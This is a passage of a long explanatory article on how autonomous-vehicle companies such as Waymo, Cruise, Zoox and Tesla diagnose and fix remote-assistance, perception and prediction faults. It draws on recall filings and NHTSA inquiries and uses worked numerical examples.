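On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they occasionally sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

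An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 40 agents are allowed to answer questions about traffic signals and each question takes 20 seconds, so together they can answer 120 a minute. On an ordinary day, the fleet averages 60 questions a minute. If the cars ask independently of one another, the number per minute typically varies by about eight, the square root of 60, so it practically never exceeds 120.

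Then the traffic lights go out in one city, and 500 cars there each request help once every five minutes. That adds 100 requests a minute, for a total of 160, which is 40 more than the agents can answer. After five minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait about 100 seconds for an answer. The backlog eventually stops growing, but only because cars stuck at one dark signal don't reach the next one and send another request.

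Remote assistance works as long as requests are rare and independent. A shared cause such as a power cut can leave many cars needing help at once. Hiring more agents would let the service handle more requests at the same time, but most of those agents would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Waymo has not published the number of requests. Slashdot's summary of the Chronicle's reporting mentions "hundreds of requests" and 1,600 stalled vehicles. Hundreds seems too few to explain the delays, since a staff of 70 could answer 700 questions in under four minutes at 20 seconds each. Perhaps the true number was higher, few agents had the right certification, or each answer took much longer than usual. Because the summary gives fewer requests than stalled vehicles, many of the cars were probably stuck for reasons other than waiting for an answer of their own.

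One such reason is that some robotaxis were blocking others, as pictures from that day show and an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars before others, which is difficult if each agent handles one car as if it were alone.

The power cut may also have affected the connection between the cars and the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Agents need camera images to answer a question, so a weak connection would slow every answer when the most cars needed help. A car that loses its connection altogether should pull over, but hundreds doing so at once can block fire engines and ambulances.

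Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He has a point, since the company could have called its cars back sooner or planned for a surge in requests. But Waymo's explanation, published a day later, makes the distinction less clear. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and kept them as the fleet grew. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars were following a design that no longer suited the size of the fleet.

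Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. For example, before a company adds more cars, a regulator could require it to show how many simultaneous requests its remote staff can handle.

During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet so that cars would receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should then need less confirmation from people, which would ease one cause of the backlog. But with people checking fewer decisions, the software has to be right more often on its own.

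The update was specific to power cuts, and the November 2026 flood again put many cars in difficulty at the same time. A passenger on Fell Street told the Chronicle that her car stopped where rain was pouring across a junction. Three specialists tried in turn to move it and needed half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane. It isn't clear whether they moved the car directly or suggested paths that it kept rejecting. An agent could answer 90 questions of 20 seconds each in half an hour, so a few such cases can occupy much of a small staff.

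When the next storm approached, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service instead of relying on remote help. The suspension began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding, and Waymo did not say when service would resume. The forecast had given the company several days to discuss the decision with the mayor. Power cuts and earthquakes come without a forecast, so cars already on the road have to operate with their existing software and whatever connection remains.

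## Correcting perception: new data, maps and independent sensors

Remote help and limits on operation do not change the driving software. To correct a perception fault, engineers have to change the perception system's output, most often by retraining its model on new examples. Sometimes they can instead add the missing fact to the map, or rely on a second sensor that works where the first one fails.

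### Retraining a perception model

Suppose a robotaxi drives into a chain across the entrance to a car park, and a replay shows that perception never reported the chain. Engineers first define what the model missed. "A chain across the car's path" is a workable definition. "A thin object" is too broad because it would include thousands of overhead wires, and "a rusty chain at dusk" is too narrow because it would exclude most of the chains the cars will meet.

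Next, they search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. The model's old output doesn't include chains, but they can look for indirect signs of one, such as a request for remote help at an entrance, or a spot where lidar measured something solid and the camera software detected nothing. They can also search for images that resemble the original.

Labellers then mark the chain in each camera image and lidar scan. A chain that is barely visible from 40 metres is obvious from five, so they can work out its position from the close images and mark it in the distant ones. Engineers add simulated variants in which the chain sags lower or has the sun behind it. They set aside some of the real examples for testing, retrain the model on the rest and the old data, and compare the new model with the old one.

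The comparison has to cover far more than chains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model found 20 of the 100 chains in the test set and the new one finds 85, but the share of pedestrians detected falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. That small drop doubles the number of missed pedestrians, and a robotaxi meets many more pedestrians than chains. Engineers would have to reject the new model or retrain it with more weight on pedestrians.

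A regulator needs to see the data to check this work. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests to Tesla. Several concern software meant to detect when fog, glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA asked how many examples of each condition the training and test sets contain, when Tesla enlarged them, and how many correct and false detections the software made. It also asked for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition. Even a sample this small would include at least one wrong label about 89% of the time if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

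### How often a fleet meets a rare situation

Suppose Waymo's fleet, which drove more than four million miles a week in February 2026, now drives six million. A situation that arises once per million miles would then occur about six times a week, or roughly 300 times a year. If Waymo kept the recordings of its first 200 million driverless miles, they should contain another 200 cases. Together, these cases may be enough to retrain a model and test it.

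A situation that arises once per hundred million miles turns up about three times a year, and the old recordings would contain about two. After a year, engineers would have about five examples, and one wrong label would spoil a fifth of the data. If they keep two for testing, they have three left for training. Finding the object in both test cases proves very little, since a model that misses it 30% of the time would pass about half the time. Engineers can turn three examples into thousands of simulated ones, but these will vary only in the ways the engineers thought of.

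There may also be a great many such situations. If a thousand different ones each arise once per hundred million miles, a fleet driving six million miles a week will encounter one of them about 60 times a week. If engineers corrected ten of them, that rate would fall by only 1 percent.

Tesla has far more driving to learn from because it can collect data from its customers' cars. In a post quoted in NHTSA's letter, the company wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 1.4 billion miles a week, enough to encounter a situation that occurs once every hundred million miles about 14 times. Tesla concluded that its software can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

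An encounter on the road helps correct perception only if the car records it and someone finds the recording and labels it correctly. Tesla has had trouble with this even for crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the company described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Near misses leave fewer traces than crashes, so they are presumably harder to find.

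### Poles, gates and smoke

Some perception faults have a quicker repair than retraining. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface, the perception system had given it a low "damage score", and it was in the car's intended path with nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

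Waymo doesn't define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do, so that a car doesn't brake for a paper bag. If so, the perception system detected the pole but gave it the wrong score, and more pictures of poles might not have helped unless engineers also corrected the scores. The last condition could easily have hidden the fault in testing, because a car steering around a rubbish bin beside the pole would have missed the pole by luck.

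The collision required all four conditions, so Waymo could prevent a repeat by removing any one of them. It addressed two, with a software update that improved the cars' response to poles and a map update that added hard edges between poles and the drivable surface. The Drive describes the software change as a higher damage score for telephone poles, which is plausible but more specific than the filing. With the map update, a car should keep clear of a mapped pole even if its perception system misjudges the pole again. The software update also covers poles missing from the map, including any installed after the mapping.

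All 672 cars had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the collision. Waymo wrote that the map work would ensure the map met the company's own specifications near poles, so parts of the old map apparently did not. Checking the map against those specifications could have revealed the gaps before the collision.

Gates and chains are harder to map, because a gate may be open or closed when the car arrives. They are also hard to detect. If a lidar's beams are separated by 0.2 degrees, they are 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, and a chain two centimetres thick can hang between them. At ten metres the gap shrinks to 3.5 centimetres, but by then the car has little room to stop.

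This repair took Waymo much longer. NHTSA cited seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. Waymo counts its software release of 7 November 2024 as the remedy. The release reached the last car on 26 December, two years after the first of these collisions. Waymo filed the recall, which covers 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025.

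The filing attributes the collisions to the way the software detected the barriers "or" the way it responded to them, so both perception and planning may have needed work. As with the pole, Waymo did not report the cause in this filing. Waymo claims that the November release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no rate before or after. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the release, and the filing doesn't state which version that car was running.

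Zoox had to correct a fault after a single event. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty robotaxis drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and emergency responders put out cones that blocked two of the three through-lanes. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* notes that NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their cars respond to emergencies.

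Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed on 8 July, covers 105 vehicles. By then, Zoox had only strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. It released new software on 15 July and amended the report the next day. Both versions of the report leave the cause blank.

Zoox found no similar event in its records, so it can't have retrained its software on a collection of such failures. It may have used simulation, staged smoke or recordings of thinner smoke, but it hasn't said whether it did. The affected software had been on the road for only eight weeks in a small fleet, so one event isn't enough to estimate reliably how often the fault would have recurred. For the same reason, a year without another such event would be weak evidence that the update worked.

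### Sensors that fail in different ways

Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses. A camera captures colour and can read a sign or a traffic light, but software has to infer distance from the image, and low sun can wash out part of it. Lidar measures distance directly and emits its own light, so it works in the dark. But its pulses scatter in thick fog and smoke, and it can't distinguish a red light from a green one. Radar passes through fog and dust and measures how fast an object is approaching. But its resolution is low, and it can fail to distinguish a stopped car from a sign or a bridge behind it.

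A second sensor can detect objects that the first one misses, but its benefit depends mostly on whether the two fail in the same conditions. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. If half of each sensor's misses instead happen in heavy smoke that blocks both, they will both miss about one obstacle in 200, which is 50 times as many. Smoke can block both cameras and lidar, and Zoox's cars carry both, along with radar.

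A second sensor also allows a simpler kind of detector. A classifier sorts objects into categories from its training, such as car, cyclist or cone, and may miss a sofa in the road because it has no category for sofas. An occupancy detector divides the space around the car into small cells and checks only whether each one contains something. If lidar measures several points half a metre above the road, the detector marks those cells as occupied, and the planner can avoid them without the object being identified.

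But steam, falling leaves and a drifting plastic bag also occupy space. As with puddles, a car can't brake hard for all of them, so its software has to determine which occupied cells matter. Waymo's damage score seems to have served this purpose, and to have been wrong for the pole. An occupancy detector also can't recognise a danger that consists of empty space, such as a closed freeway lane, and it may register flat floodwater as open road.

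Disagreements between detectors are also useful for retraining. When the occupancy detector finds something solid that the classifier ignored, the car can save the recording for people to label. This finds some of the examples missing from the training data without waiting for a collision, though it doesn't catch every unfamiliar input.

### Tesla's cameras and the visibility inquiry

Tesla does not use this kind of redundancy. Newsday reports that its cars rely solely on cameras, while other companies add radar or lidar, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed as unnecessary. There are good arguments for using only cameras. People drive by sight, and roads, signs and signals are designed for it. When radar indicates an obstacle but the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between them and may brake unnecessarily. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put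 them on millions of cars and collect data on rare situations much faster than a robotaxi fleet can.

Poor visibility limits what training can fix. If glare has erased a car from the image, more training won't help the software find it there. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls Tesla's system "essentially blind" in such conditions. NHTSA writes more cautiously that the system's performance "degrades significantly".

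NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised driver-assistance system, since October 2024. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it also developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect the degraded view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

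On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

The alleged defect is the missing warning, and NHTSA hasn't said that a car must have radar. A camera-only car could meet the objection if its software reliably detected fog and alerted the driver early enough. But the threshold for detecting fog is difficult to choose. In a made-up test with 100 foggy clips and 9,900 clear ones, software with a strict threshold might catch 70 of the foggy clips and raise 50 false alarms. With a looser threshold, it might catch 90 and raise 400. Drivers who get many false alarms learn to ignore them, and a car that also slows down each time is a hazard on a clear road. NHTSA asked Tesla how it had reduced false braking and what it had lost in correct detections. It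 also asked why an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

Tesla has tried to improve both the warning and the cameras' view. It began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

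In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. Judging by the name, the software reads the camera's raw measurements before the usual processing turns them into a picture. Raw data can preserve faint contrasts that the picture loses, so this could well help with some glare. It can't help when light overwhelms the sensor itself or dust hides the car ahead. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the capability or in which cars.

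In its July letter, NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the request points the investigation at Tesla's decision to remove radar. The title fits that reading, and NHTSA wrote that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. But its contents aren't public, and it could describe anything from a few near misses to a systematic comparison. Such a comparison would be valuable because Tesla has driven with and without radar and could measure what radar contributed.

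NHTSA also asked Tesla how performance in poor visibility differed between versions, including before and after the change in 2021. It noted that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure in its internal documents, and asked how the company defines the term. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about radar and regressions. After a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in California on 13 October and seriously injured two police officers, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

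The collisions with poles and chains show that cars with lidar and radar can also misjudge what is in front of them. The extra sensors may still be useful, since nobody outside the companies knows how many collisions they prevented. The physical argument for radar is strong in fog and dust, particularly for detecting a moving vehicle ahead. Whether radar justifies its cost depends on how often a camera-only car encounters these conditions and how it responds.

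It can slow down, for example. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared and can see only 30 metres ahead has to stay below about 35 mph to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly. To choose that speed, the software has to know how far it can see, so a car without a driver needs reliable detection of poor visibility even more than a supervised one does. A warning to the person inside would achieve nothing in Tesla's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin on 3 September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

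## Correcting forecasts of what other road users will do

A self-driving car can detect everything around it and still hit something if it wrongly predicts where other road users will be a few seconds later. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it. Waymo attributed the collisions to its software's wrong forecast of the pickup's movement, rather than to its sensors or object detection.

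### How a prediction model works

A prediction model typically takes in a list of tracked objects from the perception system and a map of the lanes, crossings and traffic lights. The list gives each object's type, size, position, direction and speed, both now and over the last second or more. The model uses these inputs to calculate several possible paths for each road user, each a series of positions over the next several seconds, and gives each path a probability.

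For a car approaching a junction, the model might forecast a 70% chance of going straight on, 25% of turning left, 3% of stopping early and 2% of swerving right across the next lane. A model that could give only one path would often give a useless one, because training penalises a forecast for its distance from the path the driver took. The single path with the smallest average penalty lies between straight on and left, where almost nobody drives.

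Training data is easier to get for prediction than for perception, because a recording already shows what every road user did next. The training program feeds the model the first part of a recording and compares its forecasts with the rest. It then adjusts the weights so that the forecast path nearest to the real one moves closer to the real path and gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything by hand, but tracking errors end up in the training data. If a lorry hid a cyclist for two seconds, the recording doesn't show the cyclist's actual path during that time.

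The model's probabilities are useful only if they match how often road users take the predicted paths. Engineers can check this by collecting, say, 10,000 paths that the model rated at 2% and counting how many were taken, which should be about 200. But a model can pass this check and still be badly wrong about something rare. If ten of the 10,000 paths were for vehicles on tow, and the vehicles took all ten, the expected count would rise only to about 210, a difference that chance could easily produce.

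### When a planner can ignore a 2% path

A planner that braked for every predicted path with a 2% probability would make the car almost unusable. If ten other road users on a street each have an independent 2% chance of cutting across the car's lane, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. The car would brake unnecessarily about four times in five, and each time the driver behind might run into it.

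The planner has to consider how likely a predicted path is, how much harm it could lead to and the downside of avoiding it. Suppose an unnecessary hard brake carries a penalty of 1, a scraped bumper 20 and a collision with a pedestrian 10,000 (all invented numbers). A 2% chance of the scrape then carries an average penalty of 0.4, which is less than the penalty for braking, so the car should drive on, but a 2% chance of hitting the pedestrian carries an average penalty of 200, so the car should brake.

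The planner can often put off the choice. A car moving at 10 metres a second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 17.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead, the car can keep its speed for another second and check again, by which time the pedestrian may have turned away or begun to cross. It can't wait any longer once the pedestrian is 17.5 metres away, so by then the planner should have either ruled out a crossing or slowed the car. At 8 metres a second, the car needs only 12 metres to stop.

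If the true probability is 60% but the model predicts 2%, the same arithmetic can make the planner keep going when it should brake. Making the planner brake at lower probabilities would cause false stops everywhere else, so engineers would do better to correct the forecast.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the tow truck was driving straight along a middle turn lane, with the pickup behind it facing backwards and sticking out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that right-hand lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither Waymo car had riders.

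The filing leaves the cause blank, but it describes the fault precisely. The pickup was facing backwards, so its front axle, the one that steers, was at the rear. The wheels on that axle were turned, which kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck and out of its track.

The direction a vehicle faces is normally one of the best clues to where it is going, because wheels roll the way they point. A trailer that swings out usually comes back into line. A model trained on ordinary traffic would learn both patterns, but the pickup followed neither. Suppose it was angled at 15 degrees to the lane and moving at 10 metres a second. A vehicle driving the way it faced would move almost 8 metres sideways in three seconds, enough to leave the lane completely, whereas the pickup kept its sideways position in the lane. A forecast that the pickup would leave the lane would explain why a Waymo car kept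 going, but neither the filing nor Waymo's post gives the path that the software predicted.

Waymo began installing an update on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall in February, after five discussions with NHTSA. In the filing, Waymo disclosed only that a new software release contained the remedy, so the repair could have been a new rule for towed vehicles, a retrained model or both.

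The filing calls the chance of meeting such a tow "exceptionally low". But both cars known to have come up behind this pickup in its lane hit it, unsurprisingly, since they shared the same fault. A larger fleet would also meet such tows more often. Waymo had driven about 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. If it met one such tow in that distance, a fleet driving six million miles a week would meet one about every 12 days. A single event gives only a very rough rate, but the fault was probably worth correcting before the fleet grew.

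### A left turn in San Francisco

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had to correct a more reasonable forecast. On 3 June 2022, one of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco, without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. A vehicle was approaching in the right-turn lane at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, according to IMPO's *Cruise Updates Software for Autonomous Vehicles After Wreck*. Cruise's software predicted that the vehicle would turn right.

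The software forecast that an oncoming vehicle would turn right into the same side street the robotaxi was turning left into, which would put the vehicle in the robotaxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner made the robotaxi brake hard in the middle of its turn. Cruise told NHTSA in a report (2022) that the car stopped to avoid the collision and "create a path for the other vehicle". But a car that stops halfway through a left turn may block oncoming traffic that goes straight. The other vehicle didn't turn as forecast, and the two collided. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that the crash injured two people.

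Cruise argued that the other vehicle's lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn. The lane is good evidence of a turn, but the vehicle's speed counts against one. A car taking a corner with a radius of 10 metres starts to slide at about 20 mph. Slowing from 40 to 20 mph with ordinary braking of 3 metres per second squared takes about 40 metres, so a vehicle still travelling at 40 mph closer to the corner than that is either about to brake very hard or not turning. Cruise would have to publish the distances to show how reasonable the forecast was. The police found the other party most at fault, but a self-driving car also has to forecast the movements of drivers who break the law.

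Cruise stopped making unprotected left turns and restricted where its cars could drive until it had updated the software on 6 July. The recall covered 80 vehicles. According to IMPO, the new software improved forecasts of where other vehicles would go, including in conditions like those of the crash. NHTSA, quoted in Shepardson (2022), *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash*, described the defect more broadly, saying the software could predict a path incorrectly "or be insufficiently reactive" when a road user suddenly changed path. Better forecasts correct the first problem, but the second requires the planner to recover from a bad forecast, perhaps by finishing the turn when stopping would leave the car across a lane open to traffic.

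Cruise said the scenario would not recur after the update. It may have tested this well in simulation, but road driving could hardly have confirmed it by then. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) records one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. At that rate, the new software would have to make about 370,000 such turns without an incident before anyone could be 95% confident that it was better.

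### The bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus was pulling out of a stop when it slowed, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving Muni bus* (2023). The Robot Report adds that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt.

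The car had detected the bus. The BRAKE Report's *Cruise recalls robotaxis after crash* quotes Cruise's filing, which says the fault occurred when the software first perceived both sections of the bus and the bus then moved so that the rear section completely hid the front one. Most likely, the software kept forecasting the bus's movement from what it had last detected of the front section. If the front was pulling away at 5 metres a second when it disappeared, such a forecast would put the bus 10 metres further on after two seconds, even if the bus had nearly stopped. Because the two sections are joined, the car needed the speed of the rear one, which was visible the whole time.

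Cruise had updated all 300 affected cars by 25 March, two days after the collision. Two days is very little time to collect examples, retrain a large model and test it in other situations, so Cruise may have changed a few lines of code that determined which section the forecast used. Cruise told NHTSA (2023) that the fault had caused no other collisions.

### Remembering an officer's signal

Recall 26E087 concerns information that a car lost too soon. On 8 May 2026, a police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop. It stopped, then drove off once cross traffic had hidden the officer. Jiemian News' *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, the defect is that a car may not stay stopped after first obeying a hand signal.

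Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo that probably describes the same collision. The report doesn't give the day, but the month and the officers directing traffic match. In Austin, at about 10 a.m., the Waymo car stopped at a junction, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had directed a passenger car into the junction from the Waymo car's right. The Waymo car slowed to yield but was moving at 8 mph when they collided. Waymo reported no injuries, though both cars needed towing. The narrative doesn't mention any officer telling the Waymo car to stop, so anyone searching such reports for disobeyed hand signals could easily mistake this one for a misjudged gap.

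Ordinary tracking does not reliably preserve an officer's command. Tracking software usually drops an object soon after the sensors lose sight of it, because otherwise the car would brake for people who left long ago. Similarly, if a prediction model uses only the last two seconds of movement, its input no longer includes a hand signal the officer gave ten seconds ago. Engineers can lengthen the history, which takes more computing, or store the command separately from the officer, as a fact about the junction.

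The stored command must include whom the officer was addressing. An officer who holds one stream of traffic usually waves another through, and a car that stored only "go" might act on a signal meant for someone else. The command should also change the car's forecasts of what other drivers will do. If an officer is holding the westbound lane, drivers on the cross street probably have permission to enter and won't expect to give way. A gap in their traffic is then a much weaker reason to go than at an ordinary junction.

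Deciding when the command ends is harder. If an officer changes which traffic may go every 40 seconds on average, at random moments, there is a 7% chance that the signal has changed after the car loses sight of the officer for three seconds, and a 39% chance after 20 seconds. Even at 39%, the car should stay put, because waiting delays it by only a few seconds, while driving into traffic that the officer has waved through can cause a crash. But the officer may have gone home, and a car that waits forever for permission will block the road, so it also needs a way to recognise that normal traffic control has resumed. After perhaps half a minute without a clear view, it could ask a remote assistant.

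Hogan also raises the problem of someone who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light. The car could apply different standards to signals to stop and signals to go. Stopping for a stranger with a raised hand usually does little harm, though pranksters could exploit it. Driving through a red light because a stranger waved is much more dangerous, so the car should need better evidence of who is giving that signal.

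Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, but it doesn't explain why the software itself took four months. It probably took that long because this repair needed more new behaviour than the one for the bus. Cruise's software probably relied for too long on an old observation when a newer one was available, whereas Waymo's needed to keep an old observation because there was no newer one. A general instruction to keep observations for longer, or for less time, would have helped with one fault and worsened the other.

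### Special cases and more examples

The quickest way to fix an error tied to one type of object is often to add a special rule for that type. For a towed vehicle, the software could ignore which way the vehicle faces and forecast that it will move with the tow truck, at the same distance and angle. An engineer can read this rule and test it within days. But the rule works only if the perception system recognises that the vehicle is being towed, and the forecasting model will still rely too much on direction for other objects, such as a car sliding sideways on ice.

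Retraining on more examples can correct the pattern itself. Articulated buses are common in large cities, so a fleet should have plenty of recordings of them, including many where the rear hides the front. Vehicles towed backwards at an angle are so rare that engineers have to create most of the examples in simulation. They can vary the angle from 5 to 40 degrees, change the speed and swap the pickup for a van. The model may then learn to rely more on a vehicle's measured movement when it conflicts with the direction the vehicle is facing.

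A model trained to give too little weight to the direction a car is pointing may get worse at forecasting ordinary turns. A driver about to leave a lane often turns the car slightly before it has moved far sideways, so the model will detect the move later. Better forecasts can also disrupt other software that engineers built around the old ones, as happened with Waymo's school-bus fault.

### Predicting and planning together

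In the classical chain, the prediction model forecasts what other road users will do without using the car's own plan. This works badly when people react to the car. Suppose a robotaxi needs to merge in front of a van in heavy traffic. If the robotaxi stays in its lane, the van will almost certainly keep its speed. If it signals and starts to move over, the van might slow 80% of the time. Without the plan as an input, the model can only give an average over the situations it was trained on, perhaps a 10% chance of slowing, so the planner never finds a gap.

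A joint model forecasts the van's movement separately for each path the robotaxi might take. In the Cruise case, such a model could have compared stopping mid-turn with completing the turn, using a different forecast of the oncoming driver for each. That might have helped, since the driver could see the robotaxi and may have reacted to it. It would have made almost no difference in the Phoenix case, because the pickup was being towed and couldn't react to the robotaxi.

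Joint models can also reverse cause and effect. In recordings of human driving, people often merge because they see the other driver already making room. A model trained on these recordings may learn that merging makes other drivers slow down. The planner will then cut in front of people who don't intend to yield. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, since they contain few merges in front of drivers who refused to make room.

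### Practice in simulation

Reinforcement learning can provide those missing attempts. A simulator recreates a scene, such as the van in the next lane, and the planner drives through it. A program scores the result, with points for progress and a large deduction for a collision, and adjusts the planner's weights to make high-scoring choices more likely. The simulator then repeats the scene with small changes, perhaps many thousands of times. The planner can try merges that would be too dangerous on a real road and learn from the collisions.

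A planner has less to learn from when it is trained by imitation than when it is trained in simulation. If the recordings don't show a person dealing with a pickup at an angle, the planner has nothing to imitate. In simulation, it can still learn to leave more room, because doing so scores better. It also learns from its own earlier mistakes, as Motional's planner does.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily correct the forecast. If engineers train only the planner, it may learn to keep away from all large vehicles at odd angles while the prediction model keeps making the same errors. This can prevent a collision, but it may also make the car hesitate beside every parked lorry. If engineers train prediction and planning together as one system, reinforcement learning can adjust both.

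The simulated road users have to behave like real ones. If simulated drivers make room for 95% of the robotaxi's merges but real drivers do so for only 80%, drivers will fail to yield four times as often on the road as they did in training. Engineers can make the simulated drivers less cooperative, but if they overdo it, the car will wait at junctions for gaps that never come. And if the simulator always swings a towed vehicle back into line behind the tow truck, the planner won't learn to handle one that stays out of line, as happened in Phoenix.

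### From a bus to a tram or a trailer

A repair for one articulated bus may also help with trams and trailers, depending on what the engineers changed. NHTSA's notice about Cruise's recall described the fault as affecting "articulated vehicles such as buses and tractor trailers" (NHTSA (2023)), although the only collision was with a bus. If Cruise changed how the software combined the two halves of any jointed vehicle, the repair should also have covered a lorry whose trailer hid its cab, but a special case for objects labelled "articulated bus" would not have.

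A tram is a harder test. It may have five sections instead of two, and perception may report it as one long object or as several separate ones. A rule that takes the speed of the nearest visible section would still work, since all the sections are joined. Anything the model learned about how a bus swings out from a stop would be wrong for a tram, which follows rails. So the same update could improve the forecast of a tram's speed but worsen its path forecast.

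Engineers can test in advance whether a correction made for buses also works for trams. They leave every tram out of the new training data, correct the model on buses, and then test it on recordings of trams. Suppose the average error in predicted position three seconds ahead falls from 6 metres to 2 for buses. If it falls only from 6 to 5 for trams, the model has mostly learned about buses. If it falls to about 2 for trams as well, the correction probably applies to joined vehicles in general. The same test could include the towed pickup as an extreme case. The pickup and the vehicle towing it were also joined, but they pointed in different directions, so a model could do well on trams and still fail on the pickup.

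The same question applies to the officer. The Straits Times describes the recall as covering commands from law enforcement "or other emergency personnel". That description doesn't include a worker holding a stop sign at roadworks, whom a passing lorry can also hide. The car should stay stopped while the lorry blocks its view if Waymo's update stores any command to hold, whoever gave it, but it could repeat the Austin mistake if the update depends on recognising a police uniform.

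## Rule layers that check a learned planner

Better forecasts and more training reduce how often a learned planner makes bad choices, but its developer still can't list in advance the scenes that will cause them. Many developers therefore add a rule layer, a set of hand-written checks that can reject or replace what the planner proposes. A rule override occurs when a rule replaces the planner's choice. The approach is attractive because checking a path is much easier than finding a good one. For example, an engineer can write a rule that rejects any merge in which the car would touch another car, even though nobody can write down exactly when to merge in heavy traffic.

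### From a proposed path to a command

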